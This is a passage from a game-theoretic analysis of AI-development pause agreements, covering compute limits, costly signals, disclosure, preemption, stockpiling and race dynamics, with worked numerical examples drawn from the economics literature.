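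An earlier draft, Athey and Bagwell's *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (2004), shows how quickly the benefit of favours shrinks. In its example, two companies each have a cost of 1 or 2, with a 90% chance of keeping it in the next period. They alternate between periods when they report their costs and the lower-cost company sells more, and periods when that company gives back some of its share. At δ = 0.764, the lower-cost company gets 57.8% of the market in the first kind of period and 43.2% in the second.

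| Arrangement | Average cost per unit |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.50 |
| Alternating shares, δ = 0.764 | 1.494 |
| Alternating shares with a longer memory, δ = 0.854 | 1.41 |
| Alternating shares with a longer memory, δ close to 1 | 1.37 |
| The cheapest company always sells | 1.25 |

Even extremely patient companies that alternate in this way obtain only about half of the possible saving. More elaborate schemes can do better if costs change more often. In another of the draft's examples, a low-cost company has a 70% chance of keeping its low cost, and a high-cost company has a 50% chance of switching to a low cost. The companies can achieve the full saving at δ = 0.69. A company that gives way because its cost is high takes the whole market in the next period if both companies then have low costs.

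The one-period favour in the two-run example stops working well before costs become permanent. If each cost has an 80% chance of carrying over, a claim of 5 raises a low-cost developer's expected cost in the next period by at most 0.48. That is less than the 0.5 it gains by lying, so the favour can't keep it honest at any δ. The developers could leave the favour owed until their costs next match, but they would need to be more patient.

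These results also assume that companies' costs are independent of one another. If costs are correlated, a cartel can compare its members' reports and penalise a member whose report stands out, which makes it easier to get honest reports. Developers could do the same for the pause costs they share, but not for their private ones.

### Limits on training compute

Developers limiting training compute would have to choose between uniform limits, such as the same percentage cut for everyone, and limits tailored to what each developer claims about its costs. Athey and Bagwell's results suggest that the choice should depend on how long the cost differences last.

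Some costs of holding back probably change from quarter to quarter, depending on whether a developer has a large run ready and how promising it looks. Rivals could then trade favours. A developer with a run ready this quarter might exceed its limit now and accept a lower one later, when another developer has a run ready.

Other differences last for years, such as how much compute a developer has committed to pay for and how much it depends on sales of its newest models. When these differences are public, developers can adjust the limits for them without relying on anyone's claims, for instance by using published accounts. They can't do this for lasting differences that are private, such as a research lead that rivals don't know about or the founders' willingness to give up profit for safety, and the theory predicts uniform limits in those cases. Nobody has measured how much of developers'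 private costs is temporary and how much is lasting, so the theory doesn't predict how far an agreement could tailor its limits to individual developers and still hold.

Uniform limits may also be less wasteful than a coin toss over which developer gives up a whole run, because each developer can cut its least useful work first. Suppose the two developers must cut one run's worth of compute between them, and each one's loss rises with the square of its cut. If the loss from a full cut is still 1 or 5, equal cuts lose 1.5 on average and the best possible division loses about 1.17. The best division would therefore avoid 22% of the loss from equal cuts, compared with 33% in the original example.

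The greater drawback of a uniform limit is that it must be mild enough for the member with the highest cost to accept, even if the others could hold back more.

Research on shared natural resources gives further reason to expect uniform limits. Harrison and Lagunoff (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design for a Global Commons*, look for the best quotas for countries that share a resource when each country's need for it is private. Countries in greater need would get more if those needs were public, but when they are private, countries that start out identical get identical quotas even if their needs later diverge. This setting is closer to a compute limit than a cartel is, because countries, like developers, gain by overstating their needs. The result is also less favourable to tailored limits than Athey and Bagwell's, since quotas stay uniform even though needs change over time. The difference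 may arise partly because the two-run example fixes the total in advance, whereas Harrison and Lagunoff's quotas determine it.

A budget of exemptions would be a simpler way to tailor limits than a ledger of favours. Each developer would get a fixed number of exemptions and decide when to use them, so a developer that made a false claim would use up an exemption it might need later. *Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020) shows that a budget of this general kind is the best arrangement for a single claimant whose need switches between two levels. But the allocation becomes less efficient over time, which would not happen if the claimant could pay. An earlier version, *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (2015), also finds that efficiency suffers when needs last longer.

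Either system needs someone to keep the accounts. Athey and colleagues suggest that fixed prices suit informal cartels, while trading market share suits a few well-organised companies that communicate often. Frontier developers are few enough for the second arrangement, but competition law may restrict what they can tell each other about their costs. An auditor could collect their cost claims and announce only the resulting limits, though these would still give rivals some idea of what each developer had claimed.

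Favours and exemptions are also worth little in an agreement that won't last. A single six-week pause leaves no later period in which to return a favour, so developers would have little choice but to stop on equal terms. Pacing over several years gives them more opportunities to trade, as long as they expect the agreement to last until favours are returned. A developer that expects to win the race before then has no reason to save its exemptions and will claim a high cost immediately.

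## Signals of cost and intention

Both willing and reluctant developers can say they want everyone to pause. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because a developer loses nothing by making them and nobody can check them. Cheap talk can help two developers choose a starting date if both would rather start together than apart, but it can't show which developers are willing if the reluctant ones gain by saying the same thing.

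A costly act is a separating signal if only one of two types of developer finds it worth the cost, because rivals can then infer a developer's type from whether it acts.

### A delay that only willing developers accept

Suppose a developer holds back a finished model for w weeks to show that it is willing to pause. Each week costs a willing developer 1 and a reluctant developer 3, because more of the reluctant developer's sales depend on the model. If rivals believe the developer is willing, they pause, which is worth 12 to either type.

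- A willing developer pays w for a benefit of 12, so it accepts any delay of up to 12 weeks.
- A reluctant developer would pay 3w for the same benefit, so it has no reason to copy a delay of 4 weeks or more.

A delay of 4 to 12 weeks therefore separates the two types. A willing developer does best at four weeks, with a net gain of 8. Rivals would learn nothing from a three-week delay, because a reluctant developer would accept it too, losing 9 to gain 12. But if only a ten-week delay convinces rivals, a willing developer has to wait that long, and its net gain falls to 2.

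Willing developers may even prefer that nobody could signal. Suppose a developer's benefit is 12 times the probability rivals assign to its being willing. If rivals already put that probability above two thirds, a willing developer would gain more than 8 without delaying. But once rivals treat not delaying as a sign of reluctance, it has to delay anyway.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has used similar reasoning to explain how distrustful states can reassure each other. A state that wants to cooperate makes a concession large enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would not make it. The size matters because an exploiter would make a small concession to put its rival off guard.

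### What makes a delay misleading

A delay works as a signal only if reluctant developers lose more from it than willing ones do. A developer that is behind loses little by holding back a model that few customers would have chosen. One that is short of compute may be unable to serve a new model widely anyway. Both may still refuse to pause once their position improves.

Suppose half of all developers are willing and half are reluctant, but a third of the reluctant ones currently lose only 1 per week of delay. That third will copy a four-week delay, so a developer that delays has only a ¾ chance of being willing. A longer delay doesn't help, because these reluctant developers can sustain any delay that a willing one can. Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 is hard to interpret because the company was short of compute for its customers and so may have lost little by delaying. A delay is more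 convincing when the developer has a finished model, a clear lead and spare capacity.

The example also assumes that both types gain equally from being believed, but in the running example their gains differ. At δ = 0.9, a developer with a pause cost of 2 gains 40 if its rival believes it and pauses, because a lasting joint pause is worth 80 and a race is worth 40. A developer with a pause cost of 7 would cheat, and gains only 8 before the rival responds. Only the first developer would therefore make a public sacrifice of between 8 and 40 to be believed, even if the sacrifice were equally large for both. But if racing alone for one period yielded 100 instead of 12, cheating would gain 96. The developer with a pause cost of 2 would then cheat as well, so no sacrifice could show that a developer would keep its promise.

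In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) find the same difficulty among states when they ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm, so it will make any up-front sacrifice that a restrained state would make. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal, and the table adds examples for developers.

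| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Scrapping a half-finished training run |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Losing sales after holding back a finished model |
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would embarrass it |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | A deposit held by a third party |

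The first two can change only what rivals believe, while the last two also make cheating less attractive. That is why a large enough deposit, like the one considered earlier, still works when the prize is 100. Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising signals, though unfamiliar and hard to make large enough. They doubt that reputational damage would be enough, because a state that dominates the others no longer depends on their goodwill. The same could be true of a developer that broke a pause and won the race.

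They also point out that a state's intentions can change with its leaders or its growing power. The cost of pausing can change even faster for a developer. A company that sincerely accepts a delay in March may discover a better training method in May, and its earlier sacrifice is weak evidence of what it will do then.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea of costly signals to AI. CSET describes a credible signal as a pledge or action that carries a political, reputational or monetary penalty for backing down. One example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude chatbot until another company had released a comparable product. CSET interprets the delay as a willingness to avoid a rush and classes it as an installment cost. The example fits CSET's definition awkwardly, because Anthropic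 would have lost the early sales whether or not it rushed its later models. CSET also warns that signals can confuse some audiences and can involve trade-offs between transparency, privacy and security.

### Looking willing and looking burdened

A developer has reason to understate its pause cost to rivals, who may refuse to pause with it if they expect a high cost to lead it to cheat. But it has reason to overstate the same cost when it is seeking a lenient quota.

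Suppose each week of pausing costs a developer either 1 or 3, and an agreement is worth 12 to it before that cost. If it claims a cost of 1, its rival is sure to join and the developer has to pause for six weeks. If it claims 3, it has to pause for only two weeks, but its rival may not join. We assume inspectors enforce whatever the two agree. The table gives the developer's expected gain.

| True weekly cost | Claims 1 | Claims 3, rival is sure to join | Claims 3, rival joins half the time |
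|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | −6 | 6 | 3 |

If the rival is sure to join, both types claim 3, as in the earlier problem of false claims about quotas. If a claim of 3 halves the chance that the rival joins, both types tell the truth, even though lying carries no direct penalty. The low-cost developer would like the shorter pause but doesn't want to make its rival less likely to join. In this example, both types stay honest as long as the rival joins no more than 60% of the time after a claim of 3.

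If nobody enforces the pause, a developer that lies will understate its cost of pausing rather than overstate it. For example, a developer with a cost of 3 can claim a cost of 1, wait for its rival to stop, and then carry on training.

A developer's incentives to understate its costs to rivals and overstate them to the body setting the quotas can offset each other only if everyone hears the same claim. If the developer could tell each of them something different in private, it would gain from both lies. Having an auditor collect claims in confidence might help with competition law, but the auditor would still have to let rivals see at least which cost band each developer had claimed.

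Research on arms races describes a related motive for secrecy. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) reviews a model by Kydd in which states that seem weak tend to arm in private to get better terms. It also describes work by Meirowitz in which states hide their strength for the same reason, even though this makes war more likely. A developer might likewise accept some risk that a pause will fail in return for a better position if it succeeds.

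### How far two companies go before stopping

Stopping first and seeing whether its rival follows may be the most informative thing a developer can do. *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier model of two companies that each stop for good, examines when this works. The companies advance at the same speed, and each one's progress lowers the other's profits. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced company and disappears once both have stopped. Each company then keeps earning from what it has built.

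Fudenberg and Koh derive upper and lower limits on how far the technology advances in any equilibrium if each company sees immediately when the other stops. The upper limit is where a company level with its rival would stop if it treated the rival's technology as fixed. Up to that point, the percentage gain in profits from a little more progress exceeds the added risk of disaster. The lower limit is where a company would stop if its rival had stayed at its starting level. The lower limit depends on the assumption that a rival's progress never weakens a company's incentive to advance.

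A company at the upper limit can safely stop because its rival will see it stop and do the same. Between the limits, one company may stop before the other. They stop together only at the upper limit, because at any earlier point each would gain by continuing a little longer after the other stopped.

These limits can still allow a great deal of danger. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the companies compete for shares of a growing prize. The hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows at a rate of 0.4. Progress raises the prize at a rate of 0.3, and a company level with its rival also gains market share at a rate of 0.5. Their formulas give the following results.

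| Where development stops | Time | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Where it would be best for both companies | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

Perfect information prevents an endless race here, but with these numbers every equilibrium still goes past the point that would be best for both companies. This happens because each company counts customers taken from its rival as a gain, though together they gain nothing from this.

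Fudenberg and Koh note that if companies could restart, the threat of restarting might keep both racing past the upper limit or hold both well short of it. The limit also depends on the danger ending when development does. If the danger continues after everyone stops, companies respond to how fast the risk is growing, not to its level. A company already living with a high risk has less future profit to protect, so more danger can lengthen the race. Under Fudenberg and Koh's modified rule, the companies in the table would have no upper limit.

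### Slow news and doubtful rivals

A company that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the disaster may happen before then. This is why the race can continue indefinitely when companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh's main example assumes that news arrives after a random delay and that the hazard is constant at 1, so if neither company ever stopped, disaster would come after one unit of time on average. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and both companies discount the future at 0.1. For each unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth about 1.2. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 units. A rational company would therefore still stop even if the news could take far longer to arrive than the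 companies could expect to survive, because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race.

Faster news creates a new temptation to stop second, since a company gains a small lead by continuing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. This waiting can't last long if the news is fast enough and a rival that keeps racing still harms the company. Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper bound on the average overshoot that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in the news.

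Doubts about whether a rival will stop training do more damage to a pause agreement than delays in learning whether it has stopped. Suppose each company is either rational or a type that never stops, and knows only its own type. A rational company can stop first and hope that its rival follows, or the two can stop on an agreed date. Faster news of a rival's actions makes it easier to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner, but harder to stop on an agreed date, because a company loses less by continuing to train until it sees that its rival has stopped.

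In the table, "trust" means the probability a company assigns to its rival being rational. The figures follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas for the same example.

| Average delay of news | Trust needed to stop on an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2.0 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

With an average delay of 2, trust falls into three zones.

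- **Below 8.7%,** both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are in fact rational.
- **Between 8.7% and 17%,** rational companies may stop immediately on an agreed date, but racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. Each does what it expects the other to do.
- **Above 17%,** stopping first pays if the rival seems likely to race on, which limits how often two rational companies can race forever. At a trust of 50%, the chance is at most about 4%.

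The middle zone disappears once the delay falls below about 1.1, because stopping first then needs less trust than stopping together.

More transparency can therefore make stopping harder before it makes it easier. Two companies with 8.3% trust can stop on an agreed date when the delay is 4. If the delay falls below about 2.3, each would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, and the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. They can stop again only when the delay falls below about 0.56, where one of them is willing to stop first. There is no such reversal in Fudenberg and Koh's later model of pacing, where neither company doubts the other's rationality and hiding progress makes cooperation harder.

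This finding applies only to a narrow range of beliefs. In the example, faster news hurts at first only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. The required trust is so low because an endless race is almost worthless. If the hazard were 0.55 instead of 1, just high enough for a company to want to stop, the required trust would be 53% for an agreed date and 72% for stopping first at a delay of 4. Faster news would then hurt at first if trust were between about 53% and 57%. The trust companies need depends far more on how dangerous they think the race is than on moderate changes in the speed of news, so developers that disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much reassurance is enough.

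### Knowing rivals' capabilities and one's own stakes

Rivals may also learn how advanced a developer is, which affects safety even when nobody is considering a pause. In Armstrong and colleagues' static race, described earlier, this knowledge increased the danger because teams with similar capabilities cut corners on safety. Emery and colleagues argue that this result depends on the more capable team winning with certainty, however small its lead. They compare races between two developers when neither knows its own or its rival's capability, when each knows only its own, and when both capabilities are public.

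When developers' positions in the race are public, those that learn they are far apart compete less, and those that learn they are close compete harder. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. In a very decisive race, public information is more dangerous than private information. As luck becomes more important, public information can become the safer of the two. Cutting corners then does less to help anyone win, so developers that know they aren't close invest more in safety, while those that don't know where they stand continue to take risks.

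Emery and colleagues also let the losing developer's carelessness contribute to a disaster. This raises the risk in all three cases, partly because each developer relies on the other's safety work and partly because developers that are behind cut more corners. In their 2022 draft, each developer chooses its safety level only once, so it can't respond by pausing when it learns of a rival's progress. The draft supports publishing capabilities when leads are large or luck matters, but gives a reason for caution about publishing them when two developers are nearly level and each thinks a small lead will decide the contest.

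Developers may also be unsure of their own stakes. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies two parties in a confrontation that continues until one concedes or a disaster leaves both with nothing. The party that concedes gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus a private benefit that it can only estimate. If both parties' estimates become more accurate, the confrontation is more likely to end peacefully. Each party then concedes earlier when its estimate is low and holds out longer when it is high, but one early concession ends the confrontation.

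If the parties know only that the average benefit is 0.5, the formula implies an 80% chance of peace. If their estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance rises to 87%. Doubling the stakes, so that estimates are spread between 0 and 2, lowers it to 79%. A developer that works out before negotiating what a pause would cost could therefore make agreement easier, even if it tells no one the answer. This result assumes that the parties start out alike and that their benefits are unrelated. If they start out unequal, giving better information to only one of them can make peace less likely.

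### Disclosing only to those who disclose

If developers could prove their pause costs, for example with audited forecasts, many might do so voluntarily. The developer with the lowest cost would want to reassure its rivals. Once it had proved its cost, they would expect a higher cost from anyone who stayed silent, which would give the developer with the next-lowest cost a reason to prove its own. In theory this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the highest-cost developer stays silent and the others can identify it by its silence.

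Unravelling can fail when the proof also reveals something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries that dispute a territory. One has a strong army but can't convince the other without letting in inspectors, who would also discover a weak point that the other could attack. So the strong country keeps the inspectors out, the other offers it too little, and they go to war. Similarly, inspections of a developer's data centres could expose an unpublished training method.

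In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each party commits to a rule that depends on the other parties' rules. A party reveals its information only to parties whose rules commit them to reveal theirs and to carry out the agreed actions. If one party chooses a different rule, the others punish it and share information only among themselves. With such rules, the parties can achieve any feasible outcome that gives each at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. This includes efficient bargains that Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled out. Those bargains are possible here because a party can withhold its information but can't fake it.

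The rules could be circular, with each party waiting for the other to commit to disclosure first. DiGiovanni and Clifton show how computer programs could avoid this. Each program simulates the others to see whether they would cooperate, but has a small chance of cooperating without checking, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. A party that cheats can gain slightly from these unchecked cases. To protect secrets, copies of the programs could inspect each other inside a sealed system that reports only what the rules allow and erases its contents if a copy tries to leak anything else.

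DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current human institution or AI system has the transparency and ability to commit that their result requires. Developers could imitate part of this with an auditor that collects everyone's forecasts and releases the agreed summaries only after receiving all of them, so that no developer risks being the only one to disclose. But the auditor would have to judge whether each forecast was honest, and an agreement to disclose would not by itself stop anyone from restarting training.

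## Preemptive moves before and during a pause

Talks about a pause can make developers race faster before they slow down. A developer that expects its rivals to stop soon, or to break a pause soon, may gain by acting first. Economists call this preemption, which means securing an advantage before a rival or an agreement can take it away.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, study preemption among companies choosing when to adopt a new technology. In a simple version, the developer that releases a model first, in month t, gets a payoff of t, up to a maximum of 10 in month 10, and the developer that releases second always gets 4. Without a rival, a developer would wait until month 10. But if its rival plans to release then, the developer does better by releasing slightly earlier, which gives the rival a reason to release earlier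 still. This continues back to month 4, when going first is worth no more than going second. Each developer gets 4, although one of them could have had 10 without making the other worse off.

Fudenberg and Tirole show that preemption equalises the payoffs of two companies, but not necessarily those of larger groups. They also find that both companies may adopt late if the first mover gains little. In the example, if a joint release in month 12 were worth 11 to each developer, neither could gain by going first. The rush to month 4 would still be an equilibrium, so the outcome would depend on what each developer expected the other to do.

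Going second can also be attractive. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* allows for this by letting the follower's entry cost differ from the leader's. If cheap copying raised the second developer's payoff from 4 to 8, the release would move from month 4 to month 8. Unless the leader can win outright, following may well be cheap in AI, because freely downloadable models closely trail the leading ones.

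### When silence looks like progress

A company may not know how close its rivals are to moving. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011), two companies work on innovations that improve in random jumps, and each sees only its own progress. The first to patent has an advantage. Each company patents once its innovation is good enough, but it lowers that standard over time because it increasingly fears that its rival is about to patent.

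For example, suppose a rival makes a breakthrough every ten months on average and will act after its second. As long as it stays silent, it has made either none or one. The chance that it has made one, and so needs only one more before it acts, is 9% after one month, 38% after six and 55% after twelve. If developers continue some research during a pause, their silence becomes less reassuring the longer it lasts.

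Publishing everyone's progress would make preemption worse in this model. When two companies can see how far along the other is, each is willing to patent a weaker innovation to be first, which makes the other even more afraid of waiting. Under Hopenhayn and Squintani's conditions, the race therefore lasts longer on average when progress is secret. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) similarly finds that rivals tend to lose less to preemption when neither knows whether the other has entered the race.

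Hiding the moves themselves has the opposite effect. In Bai's *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), two companies can investigate whether a risky project is worthwhile before committing to it, but neither sees what the other learns or does. Because a company may already have lost the race without knowing it, it investigates less. Even when investigating costs nothing, there can be an equilibrium in which both companies decide immediately without investigating. A developer that can't see whether its rivals have resumed training might likewise cut its safety tests short.

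This gives inspectors another reason, besides protecting trade secrets, to report only whether anyone has restarted training and not how close each developer is to its next breakthrough.

### The rush before signing

A pause freezes the developers' positions, so each wants to be as far ahead as possible when it begins. Suppose that gaining an extra month's lead beforehand costs a, and that the lead is worth v for each month of the pause. If the pause lasts D months and happens with probability q, rushing pays when

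qvD > a.

With v = 0.5, D = 12 and q = 0.5, the expected gain is 3, so a developer rushes if the extra month costs less than 3.

| Length of the pause | Chance that it happens | Expected gain from an extra month's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 50% | 0.4 |
| 12 months | 50% | 3.0 |
| 12 months | 90% | 5.4 |
| 24 months | 90% | 10.8 |

A longer and more credible pause therefore makes a rush more attractive. The steps that make an agreement worth having, such as good inspections and large deposits, also raise q.

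If both developers rush, neither gains a lead. With an expected gain of 3 and a cost of 2, a developer that rushes alone comes out 1 ahead, and its rival loses 3. If both rush, each loses 2. Rushing is better whatever the rival does, so the developers face a prisoner's dilemma before they sign anything. If both rush, the pause begins with the same gap between them but more advanced models, and safety research has had less time to catch up.

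Rushing to train before a pause doesn't show that a developer intends to cheat. A developer that plans to keep its promise may have more reason to rush than one that plans to train in secret, because a developer that complies can't build its lead during the pause.

A backdated baseline would reduce the gain from rushing. The agreement would base each developer's limits on its position at a date before talks began, and any model they trained after that date would stay shelved until the pause ended. If this removed a share b of the value of the extra lead, rushing would be worthwhile only when q(1 − b)vD > a. When a = 2, the baseline would have to remove a third of the value to deter rushing before a 12-month pause with a 50% chance of happening, but 81% before a 24-month pause with a 90% chance.

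Removing that much would be difficult, because researchers still know how they trained a shelved model. Backdating also penalises a developer that was already expanding for other reasons, and any developer could claim this. Dated contracts for chips and data centres could support some of these claims. The baseline date should also stay the same across agreements, because resetting it to a recent date each time would give developers a reason to keep their activity high at all times.

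### Stockpiling during the pause

During a pause, a developer can prepare for the restart without breaking the agreement by buying chips, hiring researchers or holding finished models in reserve. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 after preparing for it while still observing a moratorium. Stockpiled chips also shorten the response window, as described earlier, so preparations within the rules make a later breach more dangerous.

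A developer's decision to stockpile chips during a pause depends partly on when it expects to restart training. Suppose a batch of chips costs 1 unit per month to hold idle and is worth 6 units when training resumes. If everyone knows the end date, a developer buys the chips only in the last six months. If the pause has the same chance of ending each month, buying is worthwhile once that chance exceeds about one in six. Doubts about whether a pause will last can therefore lead developers to stockpile chips, which makes the pause more fragile.

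The cost of waiting is often much lower than this. Developers can use new chips to serve customers and give new researchers safety work until the pause ends. A finished model held in reserve normally loses value as rivals catch up, but it loses value more slowly during a pause because rivals progress more slowly. Developers might therefore start stockpiling on the first day of a pause, even if they expect it to last.

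An agreement could limit purchases, but developers without enough compute to serve their customers would resist. A staggered restart might be easier to accept. Developers could, for instance, use only a quarter of their stored chips for training in the first month and add another quarter in each of the next three. If this cut the value of the batch from 6 to 3, a developer whose chips would sit idle would buy them only in the last three months of the pause instead of the last six.

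Developers could also offset an earlier rush by restarting on different dates. A developer that gained a month before the pause would wait an extra month at the end. But the last developer to restart would be strongly tempted to start early while its rivals trained, so inspections would need to continue until everyone had resumed.

### Breaking first out of fear

A developer that would prefer to keep a pause may break it anyway because it expects its rival to do so first. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

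For the running example with δ = 0.9, the table gives the lowest chance of a breach by the rival at which a developer does better by breaking the agreement first. In the middle column, the developer worries only about the current period and will trust its rival again if nothing happens. In the last column, it has the same worry in every period.

| Pause cost c | Worried about this period only | Worried in every period |
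|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 47% |
| 2 | 89% | 25% |
| 4 | 67% | 9% |
| 5 | 22% | 1% |

A pause can hold through a serious but temporary scare, but lasting distrust is much more damaging, especially to a developer with a high pause cost.

Developers can also become afraid because they believe their rivals are. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that a company may be willing to wait only because it believes its rival sees no danger in waiting either. But suppose each developer in the running example knows only that its rival's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5.2, the range in which a developer that trusted its rival would keep the pause. A rumour leads each to see a 10% chance that the other will break the pause this period. Only developers with costs above about 5.1, less than 2% of the range, would respond by breaking it first. A developer that worked this out would lower its 10%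 estimate, and the scare would pass.

The result changes if a developer that pauses alone loses an extra 50, perhaps because its rival could then win outright. If developers saw a 10% chance that a rival would break the pause, 12% of them would break it first. Anticipating this, developers would raise their estimate to 12%, and 15% would then break first. The share would keep rising, to 19%, 25%, 36% and 58%, until everyone broke the pause. In this example, fear grows instead of fading once the extra loss exceeds about 45. Reducing the loss from pausing alone, mainly by detecting breaches faster, may therefore prevent panic better than reassuring statements.

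### Short renewable periods

Dividing a long pause into short renewable periods weakens the rush before signing, but less so if developers expect renewals. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.5, an extra month's lead is worth 3 before a 12-month pause and 0.75 before a 3-month pause with no renewals. If the 3-month pause can be renewed up to a total of 12 months, and each renewal is 80% likely, the pause will last 8.9 months on average and the extra lead is worth 2.2.

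If each renewal is only 50% likely, the extra lead is worth 1.4, but stockpiling becomes more attractive because chips bought on the first day would wait 5.6 months on average, and holding them that long costs less than the 6 they are worth at the restart. If renewals are 80% likely, holding the same chips would cost 8.9. Short periods therefore weaken the rush only if developers doubt the pause will continue, and those doubts encourage them to prepare for its end.

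Renewal dates give a nervous developer a way to leave openly, so it has less need to restart in secret. But developers may all start to expect the agreement to end at the next renewal date. Renewing it automatically unless a developer objects might help, because no one would have to persuade the others to continue each time.

### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of coming second can make rivals deploy a technology even when they expect to lose by it. In the model, two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise, each state suffers damage D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

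- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected damage is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

Suppose I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100. The suicide region then runs from V = 12.5 to V = 37.5. At V = 30, a leader expects a payoff of −6 and a follower −20, so each state would rather deploy first than let the other go first. Doubling D would raise the top of the region to 62.5 without moving the bottom. Tan concludes that greater danger doesn't deter the race, and that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged.

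This conclusion depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If neither state deploys, both get 0, which is better than −6. A state that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too, even at a value inside the suicide region. If x is the chance that the rival deploys when the state waits, waiting is worth −20x in the example, which is better than deploying if x is below 30%. If D doubles, the limit rises to 65%. So the size of the catastrophe matters unless each state is sure that the other will deploy.

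Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas rivals in a race already under way accelerate by default. That may be realistic, but it rests on an assumption about what rivals expect, and a pause agreement tries to change those expectations.

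The same assumption affects Tan's claim about warning shots, meaning disasters serious enough to alarm everyone but not to end the race. Tan argues that these won't slow the race unless they lead to new rules that change the payoffs. But if a warning shot makes D look larger, waiting becomes more attractive to a state that thinks its rival might wait. A warning shot could also lower π, the estimated chance that AGI is safe. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, even Tan's lower threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20.

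Tan's warning is more convincing when each side thinks it is the safer one. If D = 100, a state that puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 70% prefers leading to following at any positive V. A warning shot would strengthen that preference. It could still make waiting more attractive than deploying, but only if the state thought its rival was at most two-thirds likely to deploy.

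The model also compares payoffs at a single moment. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time but leaves for later work the question of how much it is worth to wait for that improvement. The damage cancels completely only if it is the same for both sides, which is doubtful for companies with different finances and motives.

Tan proposes making the leader liable for an additional private loss. A liability of 2D, or 200 in the example, would raise the deployment threshold to 62.5, the point at which deploying is worthwhile for the two states combined. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe and treats the figure as a direction for policy. *The Suicide Region* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, used a different formula, which implied that no liability was needed when the winner took everything.

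The required sum depends on what triggers the payment. Under Tan's formula, the leader pays only if the AGI proves unsafe, but the leader would forfeit the proposed deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not the AGI proved unsafe. If that forfeit were certain, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect in the example as a liability of 200. Giving the loser 40% of the prize would also work.

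### When the developer behind should pause

Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while the rivals are far from deployment, but to speed it up near the end, when a lagging state sees that the leader is about to win and deploys an unsafe system first. The opposite argument is that a developer certain to lose should stop, because racing on gains it nothing and may keep the leader in a hurry, while a visible pause lets the leader slow down.

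For this to work, the trailing developer must have no realistic chance of catching up. It must also prefer a safe defeat to a catastrophe and have little to gain from a strong second place. The leader must be able to see whether its rival restarts and resume in time to stay ahead. If several developers are behind, all those close enough to threaten the leader have to stop.

The first of these conditions is very hard to meet. Suppose a safe defeat is worth 1 to the developer behind, a safe win 5 and a catastrophe 0. The risk of catastrophe is 30%, or 20% if the leader slows down. The leader has a 50% chance of slowing down if the other developer pauses, and won't slow down otherwise. Pausing is then worth 0.75. Racing is worth 0.7(1 + 4p), where p is the chance of winning, so pausing is better only if p is below about 1.8%. If a win were worth 1.5 instead of 5, the limit would be about 14%,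 so a leader that promised to share the prize would make it easier for its rivals to pause.

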